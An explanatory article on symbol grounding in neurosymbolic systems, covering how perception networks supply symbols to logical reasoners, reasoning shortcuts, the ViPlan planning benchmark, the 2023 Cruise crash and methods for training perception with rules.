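# Symbol grounding in neurosymbolic systems with learned perception

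## What is a neurosymbolic system, and what gives its symbols meaning?

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to named variables. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe the field as a "broad church" and include both Google DeepMind's geometry prover AlphaGeometry and programs in which a language model translates a puzzle into logic and passes it to a solver. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, found that the field had no generally accepted formal definition and proposed one that combines a logical language with a function, often a neural network, that assigns a degree of belief to each possible way of setting the language's symbols.

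Research on whether the symbols mean what they should has mostly concerned neurosymbolic systems that use a neural network for perception and rules for decisions. The network turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols, which are the named variables in the rules. A reasoner then derives an answer from the symbols and the rules, which people usually write by hand. Papers often call the network the concept extractor, the symbols the concepts, the reasoner the inference layer, the answer the label, and the rules the prior knowledge, written K.

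### From pixels to an answer

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a driving example, simplified from a dataset of dashcam images called BDD-OIA. The input is one image. There are three symbols, "pedestrian", "red light" and "green light", each either true or false, and one rule:

$$(\text{pedestrian} \lor \text{red light}) \Leftrightarrow \text{stop}$$

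The car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light (or both). Nobody could write this rule directly in terms of pixels, because nobody can specify by hand which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian, so the system has to learn this.

Suppose the camera captures a junction. The perception network takes in the image and outputs one probability for each symbol: 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". In the probabilistic version of the design, the reasoner goes through every combination of true and false, works out how probable each one is, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to each answer:

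$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}) = \sum_{c\,:\,(c,\ \text{answer})\ \text{satisfies}\ K} p(c \mid \text{image})$$

Here $c$ stands for one combination of symbol values. "Green light" does not occur in the rule, so four combinations are enough:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
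| false | true | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, so the system outputs "stop" with probability 0.92. The multiplication assumes that the symbols are independent given the image. Without that assumption, the same outputs would be consistent with any probability from 0.9 to 1. De Smet and De Raedt make the same assumption in their toy example, which has a camera in a mathematics department and a rule that happiness requires coffee or a publication.

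Some systems instead replace true and false with degrees of truth, and others use the rule only during training, as a penalty on outputs that break it.

### Why build it in two stages

An ordinary network could learn to map the image straight to "stop" or "go". Belle and Marcus list the usual complaints that such a network can produce outputs that violate known constraints, which is serious where safety is at stake, and that it is hard to see how it reached any particular output.

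When the reasoner runs at decision time, it assigns probability zero to any answer that contradicts the rule and the symbols. For example, the system cannot output "go" together with "red light". *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with rewards and penalties in training, which encourage compliance but allow trade-offs and do not guarantee compliance on future inputs. An explicit layer can also check a proposed action against a formal specification and block it if it violates the specification, which is known as shielding.

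People can also inspect the reasoning. In the example, an engineer can see that the car stopped because "red light" had a value of 0.9, and if that was a mistake, can correct the symbol and run the rule again. However, Marra and colleagues note that while the trace accurately describes the symbolic step, it does not explain how the network produced its symbols.

The perception network may also be reusable. An ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In principle, its builders can keep the car's perception network and rewrite only the rules. They can also use a verification tool on the symbols to try to prove that the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road, a property that would be hopeless to define in terms of pixels.

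Marconato and colleagues point out that, of these benefits, inspection and reuse depend on the symbols having the right meaning, but compliance with the rules does not. A system with badly wrong symbols can still produce answers that never break a rule, because the rule constrains how the answer relates to the symbols but not how the symbols relate to the road.

### Valid reasoning from someone else's premises

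Logicians describe this gap by distinguishing valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and only a sound argument guarantees a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid but unsound because its premises are false.

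The car's argument has two premises. People supplied the rule, and the network supplied a claim about the scene, such as that there is a red light. The reasoner cannot check the claim about the scene because it receives three numbers and never the image. Using probabilities does not solve this problem. The 0.92 follows from 0.9 and 0.2, so if those are poor estimates of what is on the road, the 0.92 is too.

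The word "sound" can mislead here because logicians also call a whole calculus sound when everything derivable in it is logically valid. A developer can therefore prove that a reasoner is sound in this sense without proving anything about pedestrians. Marra and colleagues put two conditions on any guarantee a neurosymbolic system offers its user: the formal specification must capture what the user wanted, and the model's computations must respect the specified meaning of the symbols.

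A valid but unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. If the network mistakes a red balloon for a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, "stop" is the right answer, but the stated reason is false. So a correct answer is weak evidence that the symbols were correct.

The symbols' reassuring names make all this easy to overlook. Someone could replace "pedestrian" with "symbol 2" throughout the program and every figure in the table would stay the same. The name helps people read the rule but doesn't help the network detect pedestrians. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase "wishful mnemonic" for this kind of naming, in a passage that Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes at length. He criticized researchers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assume, without showing it, that the program understands something.

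Marconato and colleagues suggest that even careful people assume a learned symbol means what its name suggests because names and meanings match by construction in ordinary logic programming, and programmers expect the same here. Their example is a program that adds two handwritten digits, with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. A network trained to produce correct sums may well swap the two sets of symbols and still get every sum correct.

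### Harnad's problem and the engineer's

The question of what connects a symbol to the world is older than neurosymbolic systems. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad argued that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position. People can interpret its symbols, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is the question of how meaning could instead be intrinsic to the system.

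Harnad criticised the theory that thinking consists of symbol manipulation and proposed a hybrid model in its place. Its elementary symbols would name categories that learned detectors pick out from sensory input, and its compound symbols would inherit their grounding from the elementary ones. Someone who could recognise horses and stripes, and who knew that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the detectors.

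Harnad's proposal looks much like a perception network with rules on top, though today's designs are more modular than what he had in mind. He rejects the idea of a self-contained reasoning module that only needs to be connected to sensors, because he thinks it badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to.

The narrower engineering question is whether a car's symbol "pedestrian" is true when a pedestrian is in view and false when one is not. Answering it doesn't require settling whether the car understands the word. Grounding in this sense is a fact about the network's behaviour that people can check by comparing the symbol with the images. A system could pass every such check and still lack the intrinsic meaning Harnad was after. Harnad conceded in a footnote that, strictly speaking, symbol grounding is a problem for cognitive modelling and not for AI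 in general, and that a useful machine such as an automated dictionary can do without intrinsic meaning. He also suggested there that robotics and machine vision might perform better with grounded symbols.

### Two ways for a symbol to be wrong

A network whose three symbols have the intended meaning and match the scene on nearly every image can still make an error on a particular input, called a misreading. For example, suppose a person in a dark coat steps out from behind a van at dusk, and the network outputs 0.05 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "red light". The probability of "stop" is then just under 0.1, and the car drives on. The same network may get it right a frame later, when the person is under a street lamp.

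Suppose a network has learned to switch on "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. It outputs a high probability for "red light" even when the image clearly shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. This is a misgrounding, a systematic error in which the network has learned an unintended meaning for a symbol. In this case the car still stops when it should, because either symbol is enough to trigger the rule. Researchers call a misgrounding that leaves the training answers correct a reasoning shortcut. The trace would still show a red light as the reason for stopping, even on a street without one.

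The two errors need different repairs. A better camera or more night-time images may well reduce misreadings, but neither would correct the second network, because it shows no error on the measure used to train it.

A single wrong output does not show whether the network misread the scene or its symbol means something other than intended, and the border between these errors is not perfectly sharp. A network that misses one wheelchair user in poor light has probably misread the scene. If it misses wheelchair users in every light, its symbol is better described as meaning something like "person on foot". Telling the two errors apart takes many images and someone who knows what is in them. Even the field's advocates accept that misgrounding is possible. Belle and Marcus, who argue that neurosymbolic methods are the most promising path to trustworthy AI, acknowledge evidence that networks can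 learn properties other than the intended ones.

### Labels on the symbols, or only on the answers

What the symbols mean depends heavily on how the network was trained. With symbol supervision, an annotator records whether each image contains a pedestrian, a red light and a green light. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, training can detect and correct the error. Alternatively, the annotator records only the right answer, "stop" or "go", and the network has to learn the symbols without labels for them. The rule is then the only link between the symbols and the recorded answer.

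The second kind of label carries far less information. Three true-or-false symbols allow eight combinations. The answer "go" is compatible with two of them and "stop" with six, so an image labelled "stop" might contain a pedestrian, a red light or both. The answers carry no information about "green light", since this rule doesn't use that symbol. The network could mark "green light" as true for blue cars without making any more errors on its training task.

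Marconato and colleagues report that developers nevertheless train most systems of this type on answers alone, because annotating every symbol is expensive. Marra and colleagues compare neurosymbolic systems with concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict human-defined concepts and then base their output on them. Those models typically need labels for each concept, whereas developers promote many neurosymbolic designs as able to work without them. Harnad's 1990 sketch also relied on labels, since its network was to learn from sensory images "paired with feedback indicating their names".

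## What happens to a valid inference when perception misreads the scene?

Even if annotators labelled every symbol and the car's network learned exactly what each one meant, the network would still misread some images, and the reasoner would still draw valid conclusions from whatever it received. Whether the answer is wrong depends partly on the rules, because a single misreading causes a failure under some rules and has little effect under others.

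### How small errors add up

If a conclusion needs $n$ symbols, and the network gets each one right with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ symbols right}) = p^n$$

When a conclusion needs 120 symbols, a network that reads each symbol correctly 99% of the time gets all of them right only about 30% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per symbol, it gets them all right 89% of the time. To get them all right 95% of the time, it can misread at most about one symbol in every 2,300.

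The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the conclusion. Real errors tend to cluster, because glare or fog can make the network misread many symbols in the same image. Clustering helps when a conclusion needs every symbol, since the same number of errors affects fewer scenes. With 120 symbols and 99.9% accuracy on each, the network gets every symbol right in 88% of scenes if no two errors fall in the same scene, and in 99.9% if it always misreads all 120 together.

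Symbols that describe nearly the same fact also tend to fail together. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a robot arm whose planner used six predicates, or kinds of true-or-false statement. Two of them, "gripper empty" and "holding", caused all the planning failures, and they went wrong almost simultaneously. Treating them as independent risks would overestimate how often the plan fails.

The other assumption fails when a rule is redundant. The car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so when both are present the network needs to detect only one. If it misses each 10% of the time, independently, it misses both 1% of the time. Clustered errors do harm here, because if the same glare hides both, the miss rate goes back up to 10%. Such a rule is also more prone to false alarms. If any of 120 symbols could trigger a stop, and each were wrongly true in 1% of scenes, independently, the car would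 stop for no reason in about 70% of scenes.

### ViPlan: accurate answers and failed tasks

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures both the accuracy of the symbols and the success of the plans built on them. It uses vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, as the perception network. The reasoner is Fast Downward, a standard program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal.

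The benchmark has two simulated worlds with 75 tasks each, split evenly into easy, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, the system rearranges coloured blocks stacked in columns and may move only the top block of a column. In the household world, a robot does chores such as sorting books and putting away groceries, and much of the house is out of view at any moment.

The model first answers a yes-no question for each predicate, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the planner computes a plan from the answers. Before each action, the model answers questions about whether the action is possible, and afterwards about whether it had the expected effects. If an answer conflicts with the planner's predictions, the model reads the whole scene again and the planner computes a new plan. For comparison, Merler and colleagues had the same models choose actions directly from the image, the goal and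 a list of what the robot can do.

The researchers screened 21 open models and tested every variant of the two methods with the best five. In Blocksworld, the models solved 46% of tasks when they answered questions for the symbolic planner and 9% when they planned directly. In the household world, they solved 5% with the symbolic planner and 34% by planning directly. The researchers had checked that the symbolic planner could solve every household task when the simulator gave it the true state, so the planner itself did not cause the low score.

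The Blocksworld results for individual models show how little a high accuracy can guarantee:

| Model | Easy: answers right | Easy: tasks solved | Hard: answers right | Hard: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| InternVL3 78B | 100% | 92% | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 96% | 98% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 99% | 92% | 98% | 8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96% | 20% | 93% | 0% |

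Four of these models got 98% of the answers right on the hard tasks, but the share of tasks they solved ranged from 8% to 60%. Each share is based on only 25 tasks and has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the spread.

A task can require up to 120 correct answers, and $0.98^{120}$ is about 9%. The smallest model in the table scores close to that, but the best ones do much better, partly because 120 is the maximum and partly because some answers don't affect the plan. For example, the models had to say which columns were left or right of others, but no action in Blocksworld depends on that. Errors about whether a block is the topmost in its column are much more serious, because the planner needs that fact for every move. This was also the hardest question in Blocksworld, and some models did little better than chance on it. A model can therefore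 have high average accuracy over all symbols and still make the errors that cause tasks to fail.

In the household world, the answers were much worse. GPT-5.2 got 82% of them right on the hard tasks but completed none of those tasks. Even the strongest models stayed below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable". Merler and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguity, since reasonable people could disagree about how close two objects must be to count as "next to" each other. Some of these errors may therefore be disagreements about what the symbol means rather than misreadings of the picture.

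Direct planning did better in the household world, but apparently not because the models got more information from the image. When the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, InternVL3.5 38B still solved 24% of the household tasks by planning directly, the same share as with the image. It could rely on the task text, which included information about objects out of view, and on general knowledge about where things go in a house. In Blocksworld, its success rate with direct planning fell from 16% to 4% without the image. With the symbolic planner, its success rate without the image fell to zero in both worlds. A symbolic planner has no general knowledge of this kind to compensate for a wrong premise.

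GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, followed the same pattern as the open models. Averaged over the three levels of difficulty, it solved 69% of Blocksworld tasks with the symbolic planner and 13% without it. In the household world, it solved 5% with the planner and 55% without it. Asking models to reason step by step before answering did not consistently help. Much stronger models released since then presumably misread fewer scenes, but they would need to be right far more than 99% of the time to complete long tasks reliably without some way to recover from errors.

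Later work has mostly favoured the symbolic planner. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) used newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read the scene and a simulator to work out what each action would do. It reports the best results so far on ViPlan, with symbolic search beating direct planning. However, its household tasks supplied the starting state and the goal as written descriptions instead of images, so success there does not show that the models had overcome the visual errors. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) found that models did better when they wrote a formal problem for a planner than when they produced the whole plan themselves, although they still left out relevant facts. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), a study of two-armed robots, the symbolic approach did better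 by an average of 17.5%. The household result in ViPlan therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of using symbolic planning where the robot cannot see much of what it needs to know, rather than a general weakness of symbolic planning.

### Passing on a verdict or a probability

ViPlan's models answered yes or no, and the planner treated each answer as a fact. In a hard hand-off like this, the network passes on only the more likely value of each symbol and discards the uncertainty. Many recent systems work this way, partly because standard planners need a definite starting state. In *STRIPS-WM* (2026), which learns its predicates from images, a network computes a probability for each predicate, and the system rounds it to true or false before the search begins. Azirar and colleagues also use definite values and leave probabilities to future work.

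Rounding can change the answer. Suppose the car's camera has a poor view of a junction, and the network assigns 0.4 to "pedestrian" and 0.3 to "red light". With a hard hand-off, both become false and the rule gives "go". If the reasoner receives the probabilities, it computes the chance that at least one is true, again treating the symbols as independent:

$$1 - (1-0.4)(1-0.3) = 0.58$$

Stopping is now the more likely answer. Neither danger was probable enough to survive rounding, but together they were.

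This helps only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among all the cases where the network outputs 0.4, the symbol really is true about 40% of the time. Suppose instead that the network is overconfident on images like this one and outputs 0.05 for both symbols, as it did for the person in the dark coat:

| What the reasoner receives | Pedestrian | Red light | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
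| Rounded values | false | false | 0 |
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Overconfident probabilities | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Calibrating each symbol separately isn't enough either, because the 0.58 depends on the symbols being independent. If they aren't, the true probability of "stop" could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7.

If hitting someone is a hundred times worse than stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability of "stop" exceeds about 1%. Even the overconfident network would stop the car at that threshold, so a low threshold gives some protection against poor calibration, but not if the network outputs 0.001 for both symbols. The threshold is useless with a hard hand-off, because the reasoner then computes only 0 or 1.

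Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, applied this idea to ViPlan's household tasks. They noticed that a model had mistaken a radio behind the robot's gripper for a book the robot was holding. A planner that treats this as fact sends the robot to the shelf without the book. Their system instead reads the probabilities the model assigns to "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means there is not enough evidence. If "null" is the most likely, the system sets the predicate's probability to 0.5. Otherwise it calculates the probability from the relative weights of "true" and "false".

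The system uses these numbers to compute how probable each complete state of the house is, excluding states that the planner's rules make impossible. It then takes the smallest set of states whose total probability reaches a threshold the user chooses, and looks for one plan that works from all of them. For example, the plan might have the robot make sure it has the book before going to the shelf. Azran and colleagues found that this approach produced more robust plans and completed more tasks than treating the model's answers as facts.

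Developers mostly train vision-language models on questions that the image can answer, so there is little reason to expect calibrated probabilities for objects out of view. The method includes a "null" option for this reason. It also treats the predicates as independent apart from the known constraints, which the paper describes as an approximation.

The system also assumes independence when it combines successive images, adding up the evidence from each as though the views were unrelated. If the model assigns 0.8 to "holding the book" three times in a row, the system's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.98. That is reasonable if the three views differ, but if the robot has looked at the same radio from the same angle each time, the system becomes nearly certain even though the repeated views add no new information. These probabilities also don't cover doubt about what a symbol means,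 since a network can assign high confidence to a misgrounded symbol.

### Contradictions and consistent mistakes

Rules can also reveal a misreading. If the network labels the same traffic signal both red and green, a rule that forbids this combination shows that at least one symbol is wrong, but not which. Suppose the network gives 0.7 to "red light" and 0.6 to "green light". A reasoner that excludes the impossible combination and rescales the rest, as Azran and colleagues do, gets 0.48 for red and 0.31 for green. If the light really is red, this makes the symbols consistent but lowers the probability of the correct one.

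In planning, a contradiction often appears as a problem with no solution. *UniPlan* (2026), a planning system for mobile robots that handle objects, failed in about 16% of cases. The largest group, 7.49%, came from the model recognising the objects but misreading their states, which left the planner unable to find any plan. This failure is visible, so the robot can stop and ask for help. The two-armed robots also had a less obvious kind of failure. Contradictory predicates blocked planning in some cases, but in others planning succeeded for the wrong goal, and a planner has no basis for rejecting such a plan.

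Some checks concern only the form of the symbols. *SYMBOLIZER* makes the model choose from a list of objects it has already named and allows each predicate to apply only to objects of the right type. This rules out nonsensical statements, such as those that relate the wrong types of object, but a statement that passes these checks can still be false.

Acting on the symbols can expose more errors. In one ViPlan task, a model classified an open window as closed, so the planner instructed the robot to open it and the simulator rejected the action. If the model kept giving the same answer, the planner could repeat the instruction indefinitely. Merler and colleagues tried giving models a reminder of the earlier answers that had led to trouble, but this had little effect. An error that makes a possible action seem impossible can go undetected. In another task, a model classified an orange block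 as not being on top of its column when it was. The planner ruled out a move it needed and found no plan, so the robot never made the attempt that would have shown the move was possible.

More rules would catch more of these cases. A block is topmost exactly when no other block is on it, and ViPlan queries the model about each separately. A program could compare the answers and flag any disagreement. But if the model also wrongly reported another block on top of the orange one, the answers would agree and the check would pass.

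The most dangerous misreadings may be those that describe an ordinary scene. If the network misses a pedestrian at a green light, the reasoner is given a green light and an empty crossing as input, and it lets the car go. Checking this input against traffic rules doesn't reveal the error, because crossings are often empty. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as a second sensor or a record that someone was standing there a moment ago.

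### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped, started moving again less than a tenth of a second later, and dragged her about 20 feet before its final stop.

Driverless cars like this one combine software that interprets sensor data with explicit decisions about what to do next, though they are not usually called neurosymbolic. The second movement shows how a sensible rule can lead to a harmful action when it is applied to a mistaken description of the world.

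According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the software chose its response to a collision based on the kind of road user involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. In many cases the response was to pull over out of traffic, and in others it was to stay in place. On October 2 the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", so it commanded the car to pull over.

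The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed how this happened in an analysis that Cruise (2024) published with a law firm's investigation. The software inferred the point of impact from where the car's sensors had last tracked the object. The pedestrian was low on the ground just in front of the car, where the car's body blocked most of the view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but because it classified this one as a side collision, it tried to stop in the outermost lane.

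The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a suitable place to stop. The decision to move therefore rested on two false premises, one about the collision and one about the road. Exponent called the collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, and found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault. By Exponent's account, the car did what it was designed to do in the situation that the software had wrongly identified.

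In the last second before the impact, the software recognised the pedestrian only intermittently and for a while registered just an unknown object. According to Exponent's analysis, this misreading did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the rules treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The designers had made the response independent of that distinction, which the sensors might get wrong, but it still depended on whether the impact was classified as frontal or side.

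The car had plenty of evidence that its reading of the scene was wrong. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it had tracked the pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, and then acted as if she were no longer there. A camera on the car's left side showed her legs throughout. Koopman argues that when a pedestrian has probably just been struck and then disappears from tracking, the car should not move again without at least a remote operator's approval. Such a rule would connect the pedestrian's earlier presence in front of the car with her later absence, two facts that the software treated as unremarkable separately.

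A different check finally stopped the car. Her body was resisting the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a sign of a malfunction and triggered a stop. It never identified a person under the car. Koopman notes that without that check, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

The public record doesn't show whether the component that erred was a neural network. Exponent's analysis states that Cruise used deep learning to predict how tracked objects would move, but Cruise redacted most of the description of how the car perceived objects and detected collisions. The record also doesn't show whether the software had any measure of uncertainty about the side impact that it could have passed on. Cruise told the regulator that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once every 10 million to 100 million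 miles. It recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said that the car would have stayed where it was with the update.

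## How are perception and logical rules trained together?

Labeling every symbol is expensive, so the perception network usually has to learn its symbols from the labeled answers and the rules. In the car example, the label "go" implies that "pedestrian" and "red light" are both false, which is as informative as labeling each symbol directly, whereas "stop" implies only that at least one of them is true.

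Training works much as it does for any neural network. A program computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the recorded answer, and the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. However, the system derives its answer by applying logical rules to the symbols, and ordinary logic has no useful gradient because a statement is either true or false, so a small change can't make it slightly closer to true.

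Research on reasoning shortcuts has focused on four methods that avoid this problem. All four take the rules as given, whereas some other systems, such as SATNet, also learn the rules.

### Adding up probabilities

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, started from ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, and let a neural network supply those probabilities. For each training image, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the symbol combinations that lead to the recorded answer, as in the four-row table for the junction. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average logarithm of this sum over the $N$ training images:

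$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{image}_i)$$

The sum changes smoothly when the symbols' probabilities change, so it has a gradient.

To compute it, the program combines the rules that bear on the answer into a single formula, then compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The stop rule becomes "a red light, or no red light and a pedestrian". These two cases cannot both hold, so the program can replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. With 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the circuit gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, the same as the table. The circuit also yields the gradient for each symbol. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing a gradient back through a network, then carries it to the weights.

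Compilation matters because each added true-or-false symbol doubles the number of combinations, so 30 symbols give more than a billion. The compiled circuit is often far smaller than the full list of combinations, but for some rules no compact circuit exists and the exact calculation becomes infeasible. Training time grows quickly even on small problems. When Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to sort lists, the time to reach perfect accuracy rose from 11 seconds with training lists of two numbers to 245 seconds with lists of six.

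A system can learn to recognise the right symbols from examples labelled only with the final answer. In one experiment, a system trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum could then add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because errors accumulate over more digits. In another, two networks learned to classify coins and coloured balls correctly from 256 rounds of a game labelled only as wins or losses.

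### The rules as a penalty

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, used the same kind of sum as an extra term in the network's ordinary loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} - w \log \sum_{c\,:\,(c,\ \text{answer})\ \text{satisfies}\ K} p(c \mid \text{image})$$

The weight $w$ determines how much the rules count. In a system like the car's, the network outputs an answer of its own alongside the symbols. The ordinary loss trains the network's answer, and the penalty trains the symbols to be consistent with the recorded answer. If the network assigns probability 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian", the penalty before weighting is $-\ln 0.92$, about 0.08, when the recorded answer is "stop", and $-\ln 0.08$, about 2.5, when it is "go".

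After training, developers can discard the rules and the circuit, and an answer then takes a single pass through the network. But the network can still break the rules, for example by outputting "go" together with a high probability for "red light". Xu and colleagues measured this in a network trained to find the shortest path through a small grid. Adding the penalty raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path between the two endpoints from 7% to 70%. They had deliberately chosen a simple network and a difficult constraint.

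Marconato and colleagues note that Semantic Loss and a probabilistic reasoning layer have the same effect on the perception network if training reaches the optimum. The choice between them therefore affects the system's run-time guarantees much more than the meanings its symbols acquire.

### Degrees of truth

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with numbers between 0 and 1, and the logical connectives with arithmetic. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these formulas:

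| Statement | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| if a then b | 1 − a + ab |

For each training image, the program inserts the network's values for the symbols and the recorded answer into the rules, and works out the degree $T_K$ to which the rules hold. Training minimises

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_K(\text{symbols}_i, \text{answer}_i)$$

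For the stop rule, the degree of truth of "pedestrian or red light" is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as the probability. The two can differ when a symbol occurs more than once. If "pedestrian" has the value 0.5, "pedestrian or not pedestrian" has probability 1 because it is always true, but its degree of truth is 0.75.

Two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can therefore train the network differently. Xu and colleagues found an extreme case when they tried a related fuzzy method on the rule that exactly one class is correct. When the rule was written one way, its degree of truth was always 1, so it provided no training signal.

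Fuzzy logic is attractive because a program can evaluate the formula directly, which takes less computation than considering every combination of symbols. Its drawbacks are in optimisation. Some gradients vanish at extreme values, such as the gradient of "a or b" when both are already 1. Badreddine and colleagues avoid this by keeping values slightly away from 0 and 1. Marconato and colleagues add that fuzzy logic is more likely than probabilistic methods to get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves the result although a better solution exists elsewhere.

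At run time, a Logic Tensor Network takes the most probable value of each symbol and chooses the answer that makes the rules as true as possible. Some answer always satisfies the stop rule. But if the rules also said that a signal cannot be red and green at once, and the network output both, the system would still output an answer even though none could satisfy the rules.

### Working back from the answer

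Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Abductive Learning, which *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) introduced, uses it to produce the missing labels. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop:

1. The network outputs its most likely value for each symbol.
2. The reasoner checks whether these values lead to the recorded answer.
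3. If they don't, it looks for revised values that do.
4. The network trains on those values as if an annotator had supplied them, and the loop starts again.

In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, the reasoner chooses the combination $\hat{c}$ that is closest to the network's own output $\bar{c}$ by some measure of distance $d$:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'} \ d(\bar{c}, c') \quad \text{such that } (c', \text{answer}) \text{ satisfies } K$$

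Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, and the network outputs 0.3 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". Both round to false, so the rules give "go", but the recorded answer is "stop". Changing either symbol to true would explain the answer. If the program breaks the tie by probability, it chooses a red light alone (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) over a pedestrian alone (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The network then trains on two incorrect labels, with "red light" marked true and "pedestrian" marked false.

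The reasoner only has to search, so developers can write the rules for any standard solver without converting them into differentiable operations. The search can be slow when it has many symbols to revise. At run time, the system applies the rules to the network's symbols, so its answers always follow from the rules and those symbols.

| Method | What training optimises | Do answers always obey the rules at run time? | Main computing cost |
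|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Probability of the recorded answer | Yes | A circuit, in training and in use |
| Semantic Loss | Ordinary loss plus a penalty for breaking the rules | No | A circuit, in training only |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Degree to which the rules are true | Not if the most likely symbols contradict the rules | One evaluation of the formula per example |
| Abductive Learning | Fit to labels inferred from the answer | Yes | A search for an explanation of each answer |

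### Why training can strengthen the wrong symbol

When the symbols are independent given the image, the probability of stopping is

$$p(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1 - p(\text{red}))(1 - p(\text{pedestrian}))$$

If the junction's two values are swapped, so that "red light" gets 0.2 and "pedestrian" gets 0.9, the combined value is still 0.92. A network that confuses the two symbols therefore gets the same loss on an image of a red light and an empty road as a network that identifies them correctly.

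Training can also favour the wrong symbol. Take an image that shows only a pedestrian, for which a partly trained network outputs 0.6 for "red light" and 0.3 for "pedestrian". The recorded answer is "stop", and its probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, so training tries to raise it. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial p(\text{stop})}{\partial p(\text{red})} = 1 - 0.3 = 0.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p(\text{stop})}{\partial p(\text{pedestrian})} = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$$

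Each symbol's gradient is the probability that the other symbol is false, because a symbol affects the answer only when the other is false. The more probable symbol therefore gets the larger gradient. Here, raising the probability of "red light" slightly helps nearly twice as much as raising "pedestrian" by the same amount, so training strengthens the wrong symbol more.

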